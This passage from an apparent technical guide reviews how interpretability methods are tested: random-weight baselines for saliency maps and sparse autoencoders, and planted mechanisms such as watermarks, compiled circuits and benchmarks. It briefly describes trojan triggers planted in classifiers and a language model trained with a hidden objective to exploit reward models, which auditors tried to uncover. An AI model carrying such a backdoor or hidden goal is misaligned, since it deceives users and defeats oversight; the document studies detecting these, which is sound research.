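| Inspection | Several independent observations of the same component that agree, ideally including its weights | A good deal as a description, if readers can browse many examples that nobody selected; a hypothesis about mechanism | Overlooking real structure because nobody can yet measure it |
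| Intervention | The predicted effect when researchers change the component in the original model | A hypothesis | A just-so story that mistakes correlation for cause |
| Statistical inference | An estimate that beats suitable null models, with its uncertainty and an argument that no rival fits equally well | A hypothesis in exploratory work; otherwise an estimate with an unknown error | A false discovery |
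| Use | Better results on a real or proxy task than people get without the explanation or with a simpler method | A lead to follow for a limited time | A satisfying explanation that changes nothing anyone does |

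## Would an untrained network produce the same figure?

The simplest null model for a figure is the same network with random weights. If an interpretability method gives nearly the same figure for the random network as for the trained one, the figure can't be evidence about what the trained network learned.

### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made heatmaps for a photograph of a bird using Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then reset the network's weights in stages, from the output down through 17 blocks, until no learned weights were left, and made the heatmaps again after each stage. In a variant, they reset one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. They repeated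 the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing.

A separate test randomized the training data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. If a heatmap method produces the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels. In their example, if a network is trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses and the heatmaps don't change, then the original heatmaps didn't explain anything about the diagnoses.

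The researchers compared two heatmaps by ranking the pixels in each by score and correlating the rankings, once with the signs of the scores and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how similar two images are, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

The plain gradient passed because its maps changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed nearly the same however many layers the researchers reset. It computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero along the way, which makes the maps crisp and attractive. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

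With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird remained visible in the maps after the researchers had reset several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar to the original, but when the ranking included signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers.

For example, suppose someone replaces the film-review model's weights of 4, 1 and −2 with 1, −1 and 1, then scores the same long review again.

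| Word | Count | Original weight × count | Random weight × count |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| good | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| dull | 3 | −6 | 3 |

Without signs, both columns rank "good" first, "dull" second and "superb" third, so the rank correlation is 1. With signs, the second column's order is the reverse of the first's, so the correlation is −1. The sizes of the products depend mostly on the word counts, but the weights determine their signs. A heatmap of absolute values would therefore hide almost everything that changed.

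### Why the failing maps looked right

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its pictures looked much like the guided backpropagation maps, and both outline the bird. A person who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will probably take the outline as confirmation.

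The researchers also showed that a network with random weights can produce edges. Their example has a single layer, which slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products. The output is the sum of the positive results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights that multiplied it at positions where the result was positive. In a flat region such as clear sky, the results are all positive or all negative, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of positive and negative results changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with almost any filter, so the outline reflects the image and the architecture rather than anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that a similar principle holds for deeper networks.

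Methods that multiply by the input can produce the same figure for a simpler reason, which is that the input's structure remains visible in the product. The researchers could still see an image's structure after multiplying it by random numbers. The effect was strongest for handwritten digits because their background pixels are zero and stay zero when multiplied, so the digit stands out whatever the network does.

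### Objections to the heatmap test

Two networks could also produce similar heatmaps because the correct heatmaps are similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make this objection using handwritten digits. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a good explanation of the trained network should highlight it. If an untrained network also responds mainly to the digit, a good explanation of it should do the same, and the similarity is not evidence against the heatmap method. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, since many show a single object near the centre.

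Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which only part of each image determines the label. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both halves for networks without that training. In another task, images contained a digit and sometimes a geometric shape, and guided backpropagation highlighted whichever of the two the network had learned to classify. The evidence is mainly example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation's output can depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to separate one method from another.

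The choice of similarity measure causes a different problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor nearly zero. In this test low similarity is good, so pure noise gets an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, and this may be part of the reason they do so well.

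Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when someone resets the upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so the heatmap should still leave the lake blank. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer to the next one. When the researchers reset one late layer of such a network, the network's scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The heatmap also barely changed, as it should when the network still behaves much as before.

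In a test that blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP. The researchers acknowledge that blurring has a weakness, because it creates images unlike those the network trained on.

Binder and colleagues agree with Adebayo and colleagues that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation, but they reject using the amount of change to rank methods that pass. This leaves a yes-or-no test. Because the outcome depends on the task, a guided backpropagation map of a centred bird remains poor evidence about a classifier, even though the same method can be informative about the espresso and the baboon. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies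 it to the heatmaps of a new kind of image classifier, measuring the change with two kinds of correlation.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

A feature dashboard depends on two trained systems, the language model and the SAE that reads its activations. Researchers can randomize either one.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model. They trained ordinary SAEs on the activations of several versions of each of the open Pythia models they used, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The versions included the trained model, the model before training, and models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at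 the input. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one from the examples that activated it most strongly. The language model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether these were the tokens that activated the feature. The resulting automated interpretability score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity. In the larger models, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained networks. Only the noise control scored near chance.

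A random network can do this because it treats each word consistently. Suppose a token's vector x is a combination of a few underlying features z, so that x = Dz for some matrix D. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features are still active. An SAE can recover those features, and one active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to label. Experiments on simple artificial data suggested that random networks may even make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether their main result comes from this added sparsity or from sparsity already in the input.

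The entropy of each feature's activity over tokens did differ between the trained and random models. This entropy is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as the activity spreads over more of them. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a label can be equally accurate for a simple feature and an abstract one.

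In the smallest Pythia models, however, random networks scored lower than trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which trained networks did better than random ones, including a study of one-layer language models and another of chess-playing models. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Their result is a reason not to treat a high average score as evidence of learned computation. It matters less for a dashboard whose examples share a meaning but no particular word.

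### Sparse autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the opposite. They kept the trained language model and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. An SAE's encoder decides when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder learns when to use it.
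- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- With a frozen encoder, random weights decide which inputs excite each feature. Training sets only the threshold for activation and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on the open models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In their main comparison, the best restricted version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review. On causal editing, it scored 0.73 against 0.72. An editing test might replace the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places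 Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

A different version can be the best on each measure, which makes the restricted SAEs look stronger than any one of them is. The full results for one type of SAE, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, are more mixed:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
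| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 is for the frozen decoder and the 0.73 is for the soft-frozen one. Across both models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of probing, and 20 of 30 of editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equal, because each version had only three training runs.

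The editing scores also need a baseline. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.53. That similarity is little evidence about either SAE, because both scores are near the baseline. The tie at 0.72 and 0.73 on layer 12 of Gemma is informative because both scores are well above it.

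That tie depends on the soft-frozen decoder, which has more room to learn than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within the permitted distance of a given feature. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still gain a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Some of the decoder's success could come from this partial learning. They also tried stricter limits, including 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31. The editing score there was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64, so much of the performance evidently doesn't require the SAE to find the right directions.

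They suggest that the probing result arises because some of the 73,728 features in the Gemma SAE will match a concept by chance. The frozen encoder shows how dashboards can mislead. About 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, and the published examples include labels as sensible as those of an ordinary SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic activations, where the correct features are known, unlike in real models. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed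 number of the strongest features on each input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

So an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features, although how often it does depends on its design and the data. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one. The synthetic directions were also active independently of one another, which is unlikely in a language model.

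Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each measure. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the random-baseline results as one reason not to rely on reconstruction, and tests whether a feature stays active when the text is rephrased. In SAEs for the small language model GPT-2, allowing 128 active features instead of 32 improved reconstruction but made rare features 14.8 percentage points less likely to stay active after a paraphrase. This supports the criticism of reconstruction, but the paraphrase test still needs a random baseline, since a random direction might also respond consistently to two wordings of the same sentence.

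### Calculating a p-value

These comparisons all require someone to decide how close two scores must be before the figure stops counting as evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replaces that judgement with a hypothesis test, which it introduces with a demonstration on BERT, an early language model.

The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations for each sentence. In every layer, they took the main directions along which the activations varied and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. They drew the results as a grid and coloured every cell with a p-value below 0.05. Several cells met that threshold, as if parts of an untrained network had been tracking sentiment. About 5 in every 100 cells would meet it by chance, and the standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.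 The researchers deliberately omitted the correction to reproduce the mistake in the salmon study.

A second result came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Using the random network's activations, it identified the sentiment of reviews with better than chance accuracy. No statistical correction removes this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network still turns different words into different activations, and words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment. Chance accuracy is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what BERT learned.

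The proposed test runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B random networks, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The 1 in both the numerator and the denominator counts the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores.

Suppose a probe on the trained network is 80% accurate, and the researcher has 20 random networks. If all 20 score below 80%, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them reaches 80%, p = 2/21, or about 0.095, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. With 100 random networks, p would still be just under 0.05 (5/101) if four of them reached 80%.

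Twenty networks are enough only for a single test. BERT has 12 layers, and a researcher who tests each of them with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Reaching that requires at least 239 random networks, even if the trained one beats them all.

The researchers applied the test with 100 random networks to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives the random layers.

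The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they outperformed the random layers by far more than chance would explain. The test supports a claim that the model's layers add to its representation of geography, although a map drawn from the probe's predictions would have looked fairly convincing without the trained layers.

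### Choosing what to randomize

The geography experiment could separate the layers from the embeddings because it left the embeddings alone. Other null models isolate other contributions.

| What the researchers change | What stays the same | What a clear difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture and inputs | The result depends on training |
| All the weights except the embeddings | Learned word vectors | The later layers add something to the word vectors |
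| The weights of one layer | The rest of the trained network | The result depends on what that layer learned |
| The activations, by a random rotation | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular directions, such as those of individual neurons |
| The labels, by shuffling them | The network and its activations | The activations carry information about the labels |
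| The weights, by using an early checkpoint | Architecture and a little of the training | The result depends on later training |

Some of these comparisons are useless for certain claims. Randomly rotating a layer's activations doesn't affect what an ordinary linear probe can predict, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same predictions. But the same rotation is useful for a dashboard about a single neuron, because it tests whether that neuron is any easier to interpret than an arbitrary direction in the same layer.

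Shuffling the labels takes little compute when only the probe is trained on them, because the language model stays as it is. Adebayo and colleagues had to train a new classifier, since their labels were part of the original training data. Their version tests whether a heatmap depends on what the classifier learned about its task, which shuffling only the probe's labels can't test. The random BERT would pass the probe version for sentiment even though it has learned nothing, because its activations carry information about the reviews.

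### What a pass leaves open

A figure that passes the comparison with a random network depends on training in some way, but it may still misrepresent what the network learned. For example, reversing every sign in a gradient heatmap makes the pixels that raise the score for "dog" appear to lower it. If the random network's heatmap is reversed too, the correlation between the two maps stays exactly the same. The reversed map therefore passes whenever the correct one does, even though it has the wrong sign for every pixel that matters. Changing a few pixels of the photograph and watching the network's output would reveal the mistake.

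## Does the method find a mechanism that was planted?

The random-network test doesn't require anyone to know the correct heatmap, so a heatmap with every sign reversed still passes. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary network, so some researchers plant a mechanism in a network and check whether an interpretability method finds it. If the method identifies something else, it is wrong, even if its figure looks sensible.

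Planting a mechanism tests an interpretability method only if the network uses that mechanism and has no other way to produce the same outputs. Suppose a watermark and a tumour both predict the diagnosis in a set of X-rays. A network trained on them might rely on either, so a heatmap that does not highlight the watermark could be correct. Much of the effort in these experiments goes into removing such alternatives.

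### Images with a planted clue

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They paired each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene, making 100,000 images in total. They trained one classifier to identify the object and another to identify the scene. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell to chance, but the scene classifier's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A heatmap method should therefore give the objects much higher scores for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. GradCAM showed the largest difference of the heatmap methods.

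In another test, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed a classifier's output. All the methods except GradCAM and the plain gradient still scored that part of the image much higher with the dog than without it in over 80% of images.

An unchanged output doesn't quite prove that the network ignores the dog. In the film-review model, adding "good" twice and "dull" once leaves the rating the same, because 2 − 2 = 0, yet the model counts all three words. Yang and Kim used only positive scores, so a method could correctly highlight a dog whose parts had effects on the output that cancelled out.

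In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that in some earlier experiments the network could have ignored the planted clue and used something else that predicted the label equally well. To rule this out, they take photographs of two similar bird species and reassign the labels by coin flip, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts the new labels. Then they alter every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50%. On 200 test images, it would reach 60% about three times in a thousand and would almost never reach 95%, so a network that does reach 95% must be using the watermark.

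If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can also recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top. A heatmap that highlights the empty top edge is then correct, so the researchers count both edges as part of the right answer.

They trained 100 networks this way, using blur, noise, watermarks and changes of brightness or hue. In the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, practically all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods they tested consistently put it there. The best, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide credit for a prediction among parts of the image. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have put 40% there, so SHAP's maps contain some information, but nearly a third of what they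 highlight is misleading.

### Clues that the user doesn't suspect

People often use heatmaps because they don't know which features a network relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this case with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. They then added the signal to images that a network had put in other classes, and counted the network as relying on the signal if it switched to the class with the planted signal more than 85% of the time. Their comparison networks switched less than 10% of the time.

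If users already suspected that a network relied on a visible signal, such as the tag, they could confirm it by looking at heatmaps for images that contained the signal. Heatmaps were less effective for the blur. They also suggested that normal networks relied on signals those networks didn't use.

To simulate a user who doesn't know about the signal, the researchers compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on images without it. None of the methods conclusively distinguished the networks. This is partly a limit of any heatmap, since it can't highlight a signal that isn't in the image.

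Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No type of explanation helped them detect the problem unless they were warned about possible spurious signals. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only for visible signals. TCAV is a concept-based method in which the user names a concept and the method measures how much the prediction depends on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to this work, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown signals.

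A planted flaw can be in the training labels rather than the images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels for a classifier of birds and dogs. They then compared heatmaps for the mislabelled images with heatmaps for the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is a reason to be wary of using heatmaps to look for labelling errors, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps were wrong, because the two networks may have used the same pixels.

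Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans. A trojan is a hidden response, trained into a network, that makes it always output the attacker's chosen class when an image contains a particular trigger. The 12 triggers were small patches, changes of visual style and ordinary objects. Even on images that contained the trigger, the 16 heatmap methods they tested often failed to highlight it, and most did no better than an edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

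### Circuits that researchers write themselves

For a circuit, the planted mechanism has to be a computation inside the network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. One of their programs reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "xacx", the compiled network works in two steps:

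1. A multilayer perceptron marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention layer averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The network's other two layers do nothing, so an attribution graph that gave either of them a role would be wrong. Readers could tell this without judging whether the graph was plausible.

Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable in the program has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the activations. The letter-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its activations no longer matched the program's, so the program was no longer an exact description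 of the network. The original network stored each number's target position as a choice among separate dimensions, while the compressed one seems to have learned to store it as a single quantity.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train a network to use a known mechanism. They assign each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they repeatedly copy a component's value from one input's run into another's (an interchange intervention) and penalise the network if its output differs from what the program would give after the same swap.

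That penalty alone isn't enough. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the assigned component computes that too. Two other components could add x and subtract x without changing the output, because they cancel. With x = 1, the output is 5. Copying in the assigned component's value from a run with x = 4 gives 14, as the program predicts. But copying in only the value of the component that adds x changes the output from 5 to 8, although that component should have no effect on the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty whenever a swap in an unassigned component changes the output. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation data.

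The collection contains 86 small networks. In 85 of them the planted circuit is a compiled program. The other contains a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. To check whether the networks were realistic, the researchers compared them with networks trained in the ordinary way. The two groups had similar weight distributions. The researchers also ran an automated method for finding circuits, and its behavior on ordinary networks was closer to its behavior on the collection than to its behavior on compiled networks.

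They then compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what parts of a network it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection, did poorly. A refinement called EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

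### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* combines one planted circuit with much larger tests on models where nobody knows the true mechanism. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four open models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. To score a circuit C on these models, the researchers replace everything outside it with values from a different input and calculate

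f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the correct answer beats the alternative, N is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the margin is 5 in the intact model, −1 with everything replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact, then f = 3/6 = 0.5. Because larger circuits usually do better, the researchers compute f for many sizes of circuit and report its average distance from 1.

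They also trained a network with a planted IOI circuit, following *InterpBench*. In this network, they can measure the chance that a connection inside the planted circuit gets a higher importance score than one outside it. This chance would be 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour on IOI (lower is better) |
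|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The top four methods are almost tied on GPT-2's behaviour but far apart on the planted circuit. Exact patching has the best behavioural score of the four but is worse than random scores at recovering the circuit. The two columns come from different networks, and there is only one planted circuit, so we can't tell from them which method is best. The researchers suggest that exact patching did poorly on the circuit because it runs so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which misses their joint effects. Even so, the table is a reason not to take a good behavioural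 score as proof that a method found the right connections.

The second track tests whether a method can locate a variable. For the sum 17 + 25, researchers might hypothesize that the model stores a 1 to carry. If they replace the features that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, given as a percentage.

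Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly in this track. The researchers trained a mask to select the best SAE features for each variable, and another to select the best neurons. For the position of the correct answer in easy science questions, the selected neurons in Gemma 2 2B scored 63% on average across layers and the SAE features scored 54%. On Llama 3.1 8B the scores were 69% and 55%. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains new directions for the variable, scored 76% on Gemma and 74% on Llama. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the hypothesis it is tested on. But the comparison between SAE features and neurons is fair, because both went through the same selection.

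However, none of these variables was planted. When every method did badly on the carry, the researchers noted that the models might not have a carry variable. On this track, the available SAEs were no better than neurons at isolating variables that people proposed, but they may still isolate variables that nobody thought to propose.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports new results from a competition later that year. In the updated figures, SAE features score below neurons on average in all 12 direct comparisons. Two extensions of DAS did much better than the original at locating facts about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. For the city's country, both scored 70%, compared with 58% for DAS. Both used non-linear functions in training, and Arad and colleagues warn that the more flexible of the two could learn to compute a variable that the model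 lacks. Probes have long had the same problem. Arad and colleagues call for further controls before anyone treats the gain as a discovery about the model.

In the circuit track, three teams submitted eight methods. Averaging the importance scores of several existing methods improved results on the behavioural measures, as did discarding connections that raised performance on some samples of the data and lowered it on others. The results table has no planted-circuit score for any of the new methods, so it isn't clear that they recover mechanisms better.

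### When the usual score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested the behavioural score itself on fourteen tasks. Ten came from *InterpBench*. The other four were IOI, completing a year so that it comes after another year, completing Python documentation, and predicting acronyms, all in small pretrained language models where earlier researchers had identified circuits.

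Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match those of the intact model on 100 prompts, with signals from other prompts replacing everything outside the circuit. Q, measured on 100 different prompts, is the percentage of the circuit's answers that match the intact model's or, for the year task, the percentage that are valid. A misranking is a pair of circuits of equal size in which the one with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness score.

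The first test used circuits made by hand, by swapping some components of each task's known circuit for others. Misrankings occurred in all fourteen tasks, at rates between 0.7% and 16.3%. No search method was involved, so the errors came from the scoring.

They then ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a version of subnetwork probing that works on connections. Running each method 30 times on each task produced 1,680 outputs. For each method, the table shows how often the worse of two circuits had the higher faithfulness score, and the average Q a researcher would lose in those cases by choosing the higher-scoring circuit.

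| Method | Pretrained models: wrong choices | Average loss (points) | *InterpBench*: wrong choices | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

The score is still much better than a coin flip, and the average losses are small. Each circuit gets 300 test runs, three for each prompt, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a single different answer changes Q by 0.33 points. Many wrong choices are therefore between circuits that are almost equally good, and sampling error probably explains some of them. Some errors are much larger, and among the handmade circuits for the pretrained models, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings involved a loss of at least five points. Two other common scoring formulas had similar error rates, and the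 rates often rose steeply when the researchers replaced outside signals with averages or zeros.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and some circuits tolerate this better than others. To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This supports their explanation, but the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so a reader would also want to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

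"Worse" in this study means worse at reproducing the model's answers, as the researchers acknowledge. A circuit can be worse in this sense and still be closer to the true mechanism. On one *InterpBench* task, the planted circuit matched the model's answers 97.8% of the time, while circuits found by EAP-IG matched them every time, so the correct circuit counts as worse. The study shows that two reasonable measures of behaviour often disagree about which circuit to prefer, but it doesn't establish how often either would pick out the planted one.

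### A hidden objective

Researchers can also plant a behaviour without specifying the circuit behind it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, in the hidden-goal experiment that the DeepMind team discussed. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even where users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model. Three found the objective, with methods including SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

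SAE features were useful for generating leads, since some that were active during the model's answers also responded to text about flaws in reward models. This is a success for feature dashboards, because the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. But the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained suspicious documents, so the result doesn't show how much the SAE added. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar teams with otherwise equal access, some with the SAE and some without.

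### Do planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

The most common objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism may be cleaner or stranger than anything a network learns on its own. Benchmark authors mostly answer that their tests are easy. Yang and Kim say that a method that fails a simple test is likely to fail harder ones. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues describe *InterpBench* as a "worst-case analysis" and claim that methods that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

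On this view, failing to find a planted mechanism is much stronger evidence about a method than finding one. That is persuasive if the planted mechanism is simply cleaner than a learned one. If it is strange, a method might fail on it and still work elsewhere, and Gupta and colleagues found a possible case. The gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because the researchers trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. They suggest that this may explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on gradients, did worse than ACDC. Those two methods' poor results could then be partly due to how the circuits were planted. EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well, so the small gradients can't be a problem for every such method.

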